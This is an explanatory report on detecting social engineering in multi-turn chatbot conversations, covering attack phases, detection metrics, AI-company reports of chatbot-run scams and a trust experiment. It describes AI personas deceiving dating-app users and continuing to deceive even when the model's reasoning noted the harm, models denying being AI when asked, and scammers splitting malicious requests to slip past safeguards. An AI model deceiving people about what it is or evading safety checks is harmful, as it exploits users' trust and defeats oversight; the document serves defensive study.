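# Detecting social engineering in multi-turn chatbot conversations on social media

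## Social engineering by conversation, and what a detector has to decide

Social engineering means getting information, money or access by deceiving people rather than by attacking computers. The *social engineering* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary of security terms lists several definitions. The shorter ones mention only an attempt to trick someone into revealing something such as a password. A longer one, from the agency's guidelines on digital identity, adds that the deceiver does this "by associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust".

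Chat-based social engineering is social engineering carried out through an exchange of messages, for instance on a social network or in a messaging app. The attacker starts the deceptive conversation, and the target is the other party. The attacker may be a person or a chatbot running on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text in reply to text.

NIST describes phishing as the use of authentic-looking but bogus emails that ask for information or send the reader to a fake website. One message carries the false identity, the pretext and the request, so a filter can examine the whole attack at once. A conversational attack spreads these elements over many turns, a turn being one message by one party. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes one-shot lures, such as fake lottery wins and unpaid toll notices, from "conversational scams", in which the scammer works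 on the victim gradually. The opening turns of such a scam may contain a greeting, a compliment and a question about work, which harmless strangers send too. Tools designed for email are poorly suited to detecting these scams. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) points out that phishing warnings rely on signals from isolated moments and give users little help in seeing how a risk develops during a conversation.

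### The phases of an attack, and what an LLM changes

Published accounts divide an attack into different phases. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks from LLMs, lists investigation, planning, contact and execution. Sun and colleagues, who studied 11,573 conversations reported to a US scam tracker, list initial contact, engagement and termination. The lists differ largely because a victim's report can only begin with the first message. Together, they give five phases: choosing a target, first contact, trust-building, the request and exploitation.

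Attackers choose targets by collecting what people have made public about themselves in posts, profiles and job listings. Doing this for large numbers of people used to take too much skill and time. An LLM can read someone's posts and infer where they live or what they do. Du and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 did this about as well as human analysts. They add that most such experiments used curated text that already contained the personal details, and that performance would probably drop on real users' noisy posts.

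Generative AI makes scammers' first messages more fluent. The FBI warned in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) that these tools correct human errors that might otherwise give a fraud away. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns GenAI is Boosting Financial Fraud* reports that criminals abroad also use them to translate messages for American targets. As a result, advice to look out for bad spelling has lost much of its value.

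In the trust-building phase the attacker befriends or reassures the target and asks for nothing harmful. This may take a single message or, in romance-baiting (a fake love affair that ends in a fake investment), several weeks. *Social engineering* (2021), an account from before the current chatbots, stresses how patient the attacker has to be here. Patience costs a human attacker working hours, and so does remembering what each of several dozen targets said last week. An LLM receives the earlier messages as input each time it writes. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, express this for their simulated attacker as

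A(i) = F(C(i − 1), G)

where A(i) is the attacker's reply at step i, C(i − 1) is the conversation up to the step before, and G is the goal, made up of a false role and the information to extract. A remark that the target made early on can therefore shape a reply much later. Nothing in the procedure limits it to one target, and Du and colleagues expect a single attacker to be able to keep up personal exchanges with thousands of people at once. That is a judgement about what the technology permits, and they offer no count of attackers who do it.

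The attacker then asks for money or makes a sensitive-information request, meaning a message asking for information that could harm the target or their employer if disclosed, such as an ID number or unpublished research. The attack now needs the target's cooperation. *A Human Dimension of Hacking* (2020) describes an attack lifecycle whose last phase is the target doing what the attacker asked. Targets often hesitate, and an LLM can change its approach when they do. The simulated attacker in *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), which tests AI agents as targets, puts small talk between its requests and may switch from urgency to emotional pressure after a refusal.

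Exploitation mostly happens outside the chat, when the attacker logs in with the stolen password, moves the money or approaches the target's colleagues. An LLM can help with some of this, but little of it appears in the messages a detector analyzes. The chat itself may end with a friendly goodbye. *Social engineering* explains that an attacker who leaves without arousing suspicion can come back and use the same method again, so a pleasant ending doesn't show that the conversation was innocent.

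### Two recruiters

*Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (Ai, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) includes two conversations that show how closely an attack can resemble ordinary business. Both come from the paper's dataset, SEConvo, and are eleven messages long. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both sides of each conversation. They are set on LinkedIn, where people expect strangers to contact them and email spam filters are less likely to catch an attack.

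In the benign conversation, Laura of "DreamTech Innovations" tells Bruce that his software engineering background has impressed her company. He asks what the opportunity is, and she describes a job in cybersecurity. When he asks about next steps, she proposes an interview and says she needs his full name, current address and date of birth because the company screens candidates first. Bruce asks whether there is a secure way to send them. Laura offers a link to a secure portal and asks only for an email address to send it to. He gives one, and the conversation ends.

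Chasity of "DreamTech Ventures" also begins with praise, for James's record in software. Her second message already asks for his CV, personal email address, phone number and details of his projects involving "sensitive or advanced technology". James gives her the email address and phone number. Her third message asks for a scan of a government ID and for logins to any portfolio or code repository, to "fast-track" his application. James says that sending all this feels a bit odd. Chasity praises his caution, promises discretion and repeats the request. She then tells him to send everything through LinkedIn messaging, and when he admits he is nervous, she assures him that he is making the right choice for his career.

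Both recruiters ask for personal details, so a request for sensitive information does not by itself show that a conversation is malicious. Ai and colleagues call a conversation malicious if the party who starts it seeks sensitive information for illegitimate purposes, and benign if such requests are reasonable or absent. Laura's conversation is benign under that definition because a background check needs the details she requests, and because she offers a secure channel and applies no pressure.

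Laura's conversation is labeled benign, but it is less clearly innocent than the label suggests. She asks for personal information before an interview, which Military Consumer, a US government advice site for service members, lists as a sign of a job scam. Her secure portal could just as well be a phishing site, and a careful scammer might write exactly the same messages. The conversation is benign because the model was instructed to give Laura a benign intent, which Bruce cannot see.

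### What a detector could use

The pair suggests six kinds of evidence.

- Requests out of proportion to the stated purpose. A background check requires a name and a date of birth, but no stage of hiring requires the applicant's password.
- Persuasion tactics. Chasity flatters, hurries and reassures, and her progress from a phone number to an ID scan matches the "foot-in-the-door" technique in the list that Kumarage and colleagues use, where agreeing to something small makes a larger request easier to grant. Honest recruiters flatter too, as Laura does, so one tactic alone proves little.
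- The course of the conversation. Chasity's requests grow, and she answers doubt with comfort, whereas Laura answers Bruce's question about security with a change of procedure.
- Facts that someone can check outside the conversation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advises job seekers to phone the company on a number that did not come from the recruiter. LinkedIn began to offer verified recruiters a badge in 2024, which they can earn by confirming a work email address, according to Axios' *LinkedIn starts verifying recruiters to stop scams* (2024).
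- Account behaviour. The platform can see how old an account is and how many strangers it writes to. LinkedIn estimates that it catches most fake accounts before any member reports them, as Axios relates, and it meant the badge for the cases that slip through.
- Signs that the writer is a machine. These may matter where a service expects only people, but they cannot separate Laura from Chasity, because the same model wrote both.

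### Three different tasks

"Detection" can refer to any of three tasks, and a system that does one of them well may do another badly.

The narrowest task is to label a single message, for example by whether it asks for sensitive information and what kind. A detector that did this perfectly would still flag Laura along with Chasity, because it needs the surrounding turns to judge intent.

A second task is to label a finished conversation as malicious or benign. The detector then has all eleven messages, including James's unease and Chasity's response to it. This suits an investigator reviewing old chats or a platform that wants to close an attacker's account, but it comes too late to help James if he has already sent his ID. A finished conversation can also be part of an attack that has not yet reached its request, since, as Kumarage and colleagues emphasise, attackers may spend a whole conversation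 building trust for later use.

Warning the target in time is harder, because the detector has to judge each turn using only the conversation up to that point. Chasity's first message contains nothing suspicious. Her second gives some grounds for suspicion, and James gives away his phone number in his next reply. Her third demands logins, which is close to conclusive, and a warning at that moment would still protect the ID scan and the passwords. A warning during the conversation, such as advice to verify, be careful or stop, is an intervention. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a detector for customer-service conversations that makes no decision while the exchange looks benign and decides once telling evidence appears. Waiting makes a warning more reliable but leaves the target less time to act on it.

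### How to read the scores

Suppose that a test set holds 100 conversations, 50 malicious and 50 benign, and that a detector flags 60 of them: 40 of the attacks and 20 harmless conversations. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, here 40/60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, 40/50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

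The same calculation works for the benign class. The detector labels 40 conversations benign, 30 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.70. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations wrongly flagged, 20/50, or 0.40.

A detector that flags every conversation, regardless of its content, catches all the attacks, so its recall is 1. Half of the conversations it flags are malicious, so its precision is 0.5.

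| Measure | Detector in the example | Detector that flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1, malicious class | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| F1, benign class | 0.67 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| False-positive rate | 0.40 | 1.00 |

On a balanced test set, a detector that flags every conversation as malicious gets an F1 of 0.67 for the malicious class. If a share p of the conversations is malicious, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which rises to 0.80 when two conversations in three are attacks. The test set of Ai and colleagues has 191 malicious and 169 benign conversations, so flagging everything would score 0.69. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and the much smaller Llama2-7B zero-shot (with no labelled examples in the instructions), and both models scored 0.70 on the malicious class. The macro F1 was 0.75 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.48 for Llama2-7B because GPT-4-Turbo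 was much better at recognising harmless conversations, a difference that the malicious-class F1 does not reflect. Kumarage and colleagues report a similar case in which Llama 3, given a few labelled examples in its instructions (few-shot), reached an F1 of 0.679 while labelling only 58 per cent of conversations correctly.

Even macro F1 depends on the mix of conversations in the test. Attacks are likely to make up far less than half of all conversations on a service, and precision falls as this share, the base rate, falls.

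None of these measures records when an alarm came. Sun and colleagues measure this with alert time, the number of turns between the first alarm and the phase in which the scammer tries to collect. If that phase begins at turn 9 and the detector's risk score first crosses the threshold at turn 6, the alert time is 3. A detector could inflate this number by raising the alarm at everything, so they set each model's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. But all their conversations are scams, so a false positive in their test is an alarm raised too early in a scam. This rate does not measure how often the detector would raise an alarm in harmless conversations.

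Every score also depends on correct labels, which often come from human readers. Fleiss' kappa measures how much several annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. Suppose three people label 100 conversations, and about half of all their labels are "malicious". They all agree on 70 conversations and split two to one on the other 30. In each split, only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so the average agreement between pairs is 0.70 + 0.30 × 1/3, or 0.80. Chance would give 0.50. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. The annotators of Ai and colleagues reached 0.63, which implies that the three of them split on roughly a quarter of the conversations, even though they had the full text and were looking for attacks.

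## Chatbot-assisted scams that AI companies found on their own services

GPT-4-Turbo invented both Laura and Chasity. Most evidence that criminals use chatbots on real people comes from the companies that run the chatbots and from interviews with people who have worked in scam compounds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, investigate suspicious customers, ban them and publish reports on some cases. These companies can see what the scammer tells the model to do, which a social network cannot.

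The AI's role varies across these cases. Some scammers write their own messages and have the model translate or polish them. Others have the model draft replies, which a person then sends. In two operations the model also conversed with targets on its own, the only one of these uses that lets an attacker add targets without adding staff.

### Dating apps filled with AI personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case of a chatbot conversing unaided. An app studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of about 500 per persona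 and at most 94 per user, so many of these exchanges must have gone well beyond an opening line.

About three in four profiles in the feed users swiped through were Claude personas. The rest were real people, and users had no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled with in-app coins they bought. The studio instructed Claude never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visits, kept track of users who seemed to doubt that their match was human, and showed recorded footage if none of the real people were free.

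The real people were gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They handled the live calls and follows that Claude could not, which helped to convince users that the app was authentic. A small model from another company proposed three replies for each matched user, and the worker tapped one. The tap stopped any reply that Claude was about to send, which suggests that Claude also answered for workers who were slow to respond. The network thus used AI in two of its possible roles, with Claude conversing unaided and the smaller model drafting for humans.

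A live video call is a sensible way to check that a match is a real person, but some matches on these apps would have passed that check. A user who had seen one real worker on camera might then have trusted the other profiles, most of which were run by Claude.

The personas also did not need to ask for money, a request that many detectors look for, because the apps charged for the conversation. A persona only had to keep the user writing. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion product, and that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any exchange. The developer of an honest companion app might also instruct its model to stay in character. The fraud was the promise that users would be talking to real people, and a detector would need information about that promise to recognise it.

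In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in persona anyway. In some of these exchanges, users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The model that plays the attacker is therefore a poor safeguard by itself, even when its reasoning identifies the harm.

Users could not rely on the platform either, because the attacker owned it. Apple and Google, whose app stores distribute such apps, were the closest to a neutral party. The studio had designed the apps to hide their outside payment route during store review and to look unrelated to one another. Anthropic shared its findings about the evasion with both companies.

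Anthropic published no estimate of the users' losses and did not name the studio. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 noted both omissions in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), adding that the account was one-sided and had not yet been independently verified. The counts of personas and messages deserve more confidence than any guess about harm, because Anthropic could directly observe the traffic but not what users paid.

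### Scams with people at the keyboard

Anthropic calls the dating network a "cousin" of an operation from the year before. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that offered AI tools to romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. That figure counts scammers, or at least the people the bot was marketed to, rather than victims. The bot gave access to several models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", the one for emotionally intelligent replies. In one exchange, a user asked it for a compliment to send to a prospective victim. The AI drafted messages, but a person still ran each conversation. Anthropic thought the bot was especially useful to scammers writing in a foreign language, since it supported campaigns aimed at the United States, Japan and Korea.

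Translation was prominent in OpenAI's early cases. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that translated and wrote short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. This network often looked for targets on social media. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), it frequently approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. In June 2025, OpenAI described another network, probably also Cambodian, that offered high pay for trivial jobs such as liking posts. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation, including translating conversational sentences between Chinese and other languages.

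The scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait" used an AI chatbot for part of the conversation with its targets. OpenAI reported the scam in February 2026 and said it was highly likely to have come from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", then paid to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts or fine dining. The advertisements linked to the chatbot, which was instructed to act as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram.

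On Telegram, some of the receptionist's messages were automated, and human operators using ChatGPT sent the others. The messages became more romantic and sexual, and the receptionist invited the man to join a dating platform. The platform showed profiles of supposedly available women and a feed congratulating fictitious clients on their prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. The mentor was a person who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete "tasks". Each task required a larger payment than the last, for things such as a VIP card or a hotel deposit. The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill". Judging by messages they pasted into ChatGPT, they blocked a victim once he had paid as much as he could.

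So the AI worked alone at first contact, shared the trust-building with people, and mainly drafted and translated once the payments began. OpenAI doesn't explain why the work was divided this way. One plausible reason is that a mistake matters much less when a stranger has just clicked on an advertisement than when he is about to pay. With this division of labour, a detector for machine-written dialogue would encounter quite different mixtures of human and AI text at different points in the same scam.

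The same OpenAI publication covers "False Witness", in which scammers posed as lawyers and US officials and offered to recover money people had already lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT most often to translate private messages, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in a lawyer's style. They also used it to produce fake bar membership cards and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings about the scam, which gives the case some support from outside OpenAI.

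OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, Cambodia. The network ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time and often combined them. Some operators used dating personas to build trust and then introduced fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others accused targets of serious crimes and told them they owed fines. The network used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to produce images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. OpenAI does not report any chatbot that conversed with targets on its own.

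OpenAI divides such scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. These correspond loosely to first contact, trust-building and the request. But the zing can use fear or excitement as well as affection, and it may come in the first message. For example, a scammer posing as a police officer doesn't need to befriend the target. A detector built around slow trust-building would therefore work better on the Poipet network's romance scams than on its threats.

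The network may have kept people doing the chatting partly because an employer who holds workers in debt gains less from the working hours an LLM saves. Some users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines with ChatGPT, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI says it cannot determine any individual's circumstances, though the material fits public reporting on forced labour in scam compounds.

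The published cases are weak evidence of steady progress from translation in early 2025 to full automation in 2026. The July 2026 network doesn't fit that sequence, and Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. A company that selects cases for novelty will publish the first automated scam and leave out many routine ones that use a chatbot for translation. The cases do show that chatbots are now in commercial use to converse with thousands of people without human help, but not how common this is.

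### How the companies found the scams

The companies identify the first lead in only two of the five main cases.

| Operation | Reported by | AI's part in the conversations | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot, August 2025 | Anthropic | Drafting | Independent researcher |
| Date Bait, February 2026 | OpenAI | Unaided at first, later also drafting and translation | Not stated |
| False Witness, February 2026 | OpenAI | Mostly translation | Not stated |
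| Poipet network, July 2026 | OpenAI | Translation and drafting | WhatsApp |
| Dating apps, September 2026 | Anthropic | Unaided, with another company's model drafting for workers | Not stated |

Both known leads came from outside OpenAI. WhatsApp can see that an account is writing to strangers, and OpenAI can see what the account's owner asks ChatGPT to do, so each company has evidence the other lacks. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had also identified activity related to the romance-baiting network that OpenAI reported in early 2025.

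Once an investigation was under way, much of the evidence came from the scammers' own prompts. The people behind Date Bait asked ChatGPT to prepare daily reports that listed each target with an estimated "kill" value. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Such prompts are far more incriminating than a flirtatious message, and they would never pass through the target's messaging app. In the dating-app case, Anthropic cites developer documentation showing how the apps hid features from store reviewers. It may have had this documentation because the studio had used Claude to build the apps. None of the five scams is reported to have been caught by a detector that recognised it from the dialogue alone.

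Small clues in the prompts can also expose a false identity. In a case that OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", a few accounts drafted English emails, supposedly from a Hong Kong consultancy, that resembled social engineering. Some of the consultancy's purported staff had LinkedIn profiles. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters usual in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. Recipients could not see this clue because the finished emails were in English.

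Malicious intent is harder to detect from prompts when the scammer divides up the work. Anthropic describes an Iranian developer of phishing pages and malware who broke projects into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently when the developer spread the work over smaller, later sessions. Conversational attacks are hard to detect for the same reason.

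Account data can help detect scams that the text does not reveal. The dating-app studio reached Claude through resellers in China and used many throwaway accounts. Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts. These measures can work before a user enters any text. In October 2024, a North Korean group known for making fake job offers to software developers opened four accounts with Anthropic, whose automated checks immediately banned two of them. The group abandoned the other two without entering a prompt. Anthropic believes the group may have wanted help with phishing messages for LinkedIn, where Chasity also recruited.

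### What the companies cannot count

Neither company has published a detection rate for scams. Calculating recall would require the total number of scams on the service, including those nobody noticed, and calculating precision would require the number of innocent customers among those banned. The case reports give neither number. If a company reports more cases than it did the year before, the reason could be more scams, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

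The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of activity. OpenAI judges that Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, based mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. Scammers who report to supervisors have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI estimates that the Poipet network targeted possibly hundreds of people across all its schemes, but could not verify the losses that users mentioned. Romance-scam losses rose 38 per cent in 2025 to nearly $1 billion, according to FBI data cited in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, but KSL gives no figure for the share that involved AI.

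Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people it bans increasingly appear to use several models. The dating-app studio also used separate models for conversation, reply suggestions and images. Anthropic could describe the whole network because Claude wrote most of the messages. The company behind the reply suggestions would have seen short, ordinary answers to romantic messages, and might have had little reason to investigate.

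Banning accounts may interrupt an operation only briefly. Anthropic reports that another customer, who resold access to researchers in countries it does not serve, was back within days of a ban in May 2026. It does not report whether the dating-app studio has tried to return. A ban also has no effect on a model that runs on the operator's own computers. In the same publication, Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service but ran the finished product on local models, so the ban stopped further development but the system kept working. A scammer with a downloaded model could likewise hold every conversation without sending any of it to an AI company. Only the target and the service carrying the messages could then notice the scam, and the service, unlike an AI company, can also warn the target directly.

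## Experiments in which chatbots won people's trust and information

The companies' case reports show chatbots conversing with thousands of people, but not whether a human scammer would have won more or less trust from the same people. To compare the two, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, ran an experiment in which each participant texted with both a person and an LLM. They also interviewed romance-baiting insiders and tested whether commercial safety filters detect such conversations.

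### Who does the talking in a scam compound

Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send out large numbers of opening messages, such as texts supposedly meant for someone else. Within the first few conversations, they must learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. They drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply, and persuade the rest to move to an encrypted messaging app, where the social network can no longer detect the scam.

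In the Line, the trust-building phase, the worker sends daily messages for weeks or months and only gradually brings up investment. In the Sinker, senior staff lead the target to a fake investment platform, show early gains, often allow a small real withdrawal, and then press for larger sums. The social network where the worker and target met may therefore carry only the Hook, before there is much romance or any mention of money to detect.

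The researchers based this account on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. The insiders included 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in senior or specialised roles, such as compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on the Hook and the Line. The paper's abstract presents this as the share of "scam labor" in general, but data from a single division can't establish that. The evidence that scammers split up the work is broader, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

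From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in drafts for polishing or translation, or pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply. Fewer than 35 per cent described more ambitious uses, such as generating many versions of an opening message or having one worker run several chats at once with a model's help. Nobody reported an LLM handling the entire Line, or a whole scam, without people.

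The insiders' main explanation was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Compounds can also earn money from the workers. One insider's family paid $40,000 to get that insider out of Myanmar. This supports the suggestion that the Poipet network had little financial reason to replace its staff.

The 34 interviews are good evidence that ChatGPT had become an ordinary office tool in the compounds the interviewees knew. They cannot show what share of the industry uses it, because the researchers recruited interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. The accounts also predate the dating apps on which Anthropic found Claude conversing unaided in April 2026.

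### A week on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part only in a pilot, and ten of the other 32 withdrew, which left 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. They believed they were helping to study how people form relationships online. For seven days, each texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day per partner, without knowing that one was an LLM. The rules excluded calls, voice notes, pictures and links.

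Both partners posed as someone of the opposite sex from the participant, kept the conversation platonic, and followed a seven-day plan drawn from scammers' playbooks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the LLM partner's messages, and GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so that the persona could refer to it later. Other components made the timing and style resemble human texting, and resumed contact after a long silence if the participant seemed open to it. The LLM's plan moved from small talk to personal matters. On the fourth day the persona pretended to be ill to gain sympathy, and on the fifth it mentioned an app it was helping a friend improve. On the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

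Participants then rated each partner on three established scales covering emotional trust and reliability, trust in online communication, and connection during a conversation. Across all the scales, the LLM averaged 3.78 out of 5 and the human 3.31, according to Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). The difference has a p-value of 0.007, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both partners equally. The LLM's lead was clearest in emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability and online trust, but those differences could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085).

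The LLM also persuaded more participants to install an app, 46 per cent (about 10 people) compared with 18 per cent (about 4) for the human partner. Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the LLM. One called the conversations "almost addictive".

The LLM made mistakes that might have exposed it. It forgot one participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but people accepted its excuse that it was being forgetful. Another participant suspected it was an AI because its replies were so kind, but asked it and believed its denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained signs that participants noticed, or could remember, but had not acted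 on.

### How much the comparison proves

The result for trust is stronger than the result for compliance. Gressel and colleagues call the LLM's compliance rate significantly higher but report no statistical test of the difference. Every participant received both requests, so only those who agreed to one and refused the other provide evidence about which partner was more persuasive. If all four people who obliged the human also obliged the LLM, six people obliged only the LLM and none obliged only the human. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, gives p = 0.03 in that case. If three of the four obliged both, the split is seven to one and p is 0.07. If none obliged both, p is 0.18. The reported percentages fit all of these cases, so the difference may or may not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

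The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and came mostly from a university. They reply that such people probably know more about technology than a syndicate's usual targets, so a deception that works on them should work even better on others. This addresses the concern about who took part, but not the small sample size. Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a reason for trust that a scammer's target lacks. This probably raised both compliance rates, but it cannot explain the difference between them.

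Nearly a third of those who started the main study withdrew. According to the paper, they left because of time or lack of interest, and none left because of harm. Everyone who stayed rated both partners, so the withdrawals did not give either partner an easier group. But a real scammer would also lose people who tire of chatting with strangers, and those who remained in the study had agreed to keep talking every day. Gressel and colleagues accept that this requirement rules out any conclusion about the Hook, the stage where many targets stop replying.

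The human partners are a larger problem for the claim that LLMs outperform scammers. They worked at the university, had six hours of training over two days, and took part as one of their regular duties. Wired reports that the researchers describe the human texter as an expert in romance scams, which is hard to reconcile with that training. The paper acknowledges that real scammers have months of practice and the desperate motivation of forced labour, so its human partners were probably less effective than a syndicate's scammers. A more skilled human might have narrowed or closed the gap.

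Some of the LLM's lead may also be due to how it replied within minutes and restarted lapsed conversations. A scammer would have little reason to care whether the lead came from this persistence, since using an LLM would provide it too.

The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, and the LLM recommended a productivity app that its persona had supposedly helped improve. Someone might well install an app to help a friend and ignore a game. The researchers told Wired that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could have made the comparison fair without making the requests identical by swapping the apps and pretexts between the partners for half of the participants.

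The remaining differences from a real scam are due to ethical limits. The chats were platonic, but Gressel and colleagues say romance-baiting can be based on either romantic or platonic trust. The chats lasted only a week, but they argue that the Line often needs to build only enough trust to hand the target over to senior staff. They say installing a free app is much less risky than investing money, so the 46 per cent figure does not predict how many people would lose money.

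*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) overlooks these limits when it cites the experiment as "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators". The data better support Gressel and colleagues' own conclusion that LLMs "may match humans in building emotional trust". That still matters for detectors, because an LLM kept up a believable relationship for a week with people who had a human partner to compare it with.

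### Why the safety filters missed the conversations

One safeguard that might have stopped such an agent is for the model to disclose that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 play the persona and challenged each of them 100 times in plain language, but none ever disclosed it.

Wired reports that the team has since repeated the test on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the questioner objected that the deception was unethical. When the questioner simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude in none.

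Anthropic told Wired that it has added fraud detection since the experiment and that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 per cent of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request to invest, not just the friendly phase.

The other safeguard is a content filter, a separate program that checks messages for harmful material. The researchers tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. Sending real victims' chats to outside companies would have been unethical, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 250 conversations of each of four kinds. The romance-baiting conversations covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and ended before the Sinker. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40 per cent of them for realism. The filters checked one message at a time, and a conversation counted as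 flagged if any message in it was flagged.

| Share of conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Gressel and colleagues report that the filters detected 0.0 per cent of the romance-baiting dialogues, a figure that counts only justified flags. Their table shows that the filters did flag some dialogues, but they classed every one of those flags as a mistake. OpenAI's tool, for example, had flagged an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. An LLM judged whether each flag was justified, according to the *USENIX Security '26 Artifact Appendix* (2026) by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues.

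If recall counts every flagged scam regardless of why it was flagged, as it does for other detectors, OpenAI's tool caught 47 of the 250 romance scams and wrongly flagged one ordinary chat. A platform could not rely on that difference, because when one message is enough to flag a conversation, more than 200 turns give the filter many chances to make a mistake. Long, affectionate chats between real couples might trigger it just as often.

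OpenAI's tool and Perspective mainly detect toxic and harmful language. They missed every tax scam as well, despite the threats in them, so their results are little help in understanding romance-baiting. Llama Guard 3's results are more informative because its categories include non-violent crime. It caught nearly all of the tax scams, which use urgent and threatening language, but almost none of the romance-baiting, where each message is friendly and nobody has yet asked for money. A stricter threshold would therefore mostly flag more harmless affectionate messages.

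Gressel and colleagues propose analysing how a conversation develops, for example whether intimacy grows quickly and then gives way to talk of investment. They did not test a detector that does this. In *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (2026), the same team concludes that defences cannot rely on checking individual messages alone, and recommends that people verify a contact's identity outside the chat.

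This proposal becomes more complicated when a person takes over from an LLM, because the company that runs the model may see only the Line. The messaging service might see the Sinker too, since one insider described a manager taking over the same account once the victim had agreed to invest.

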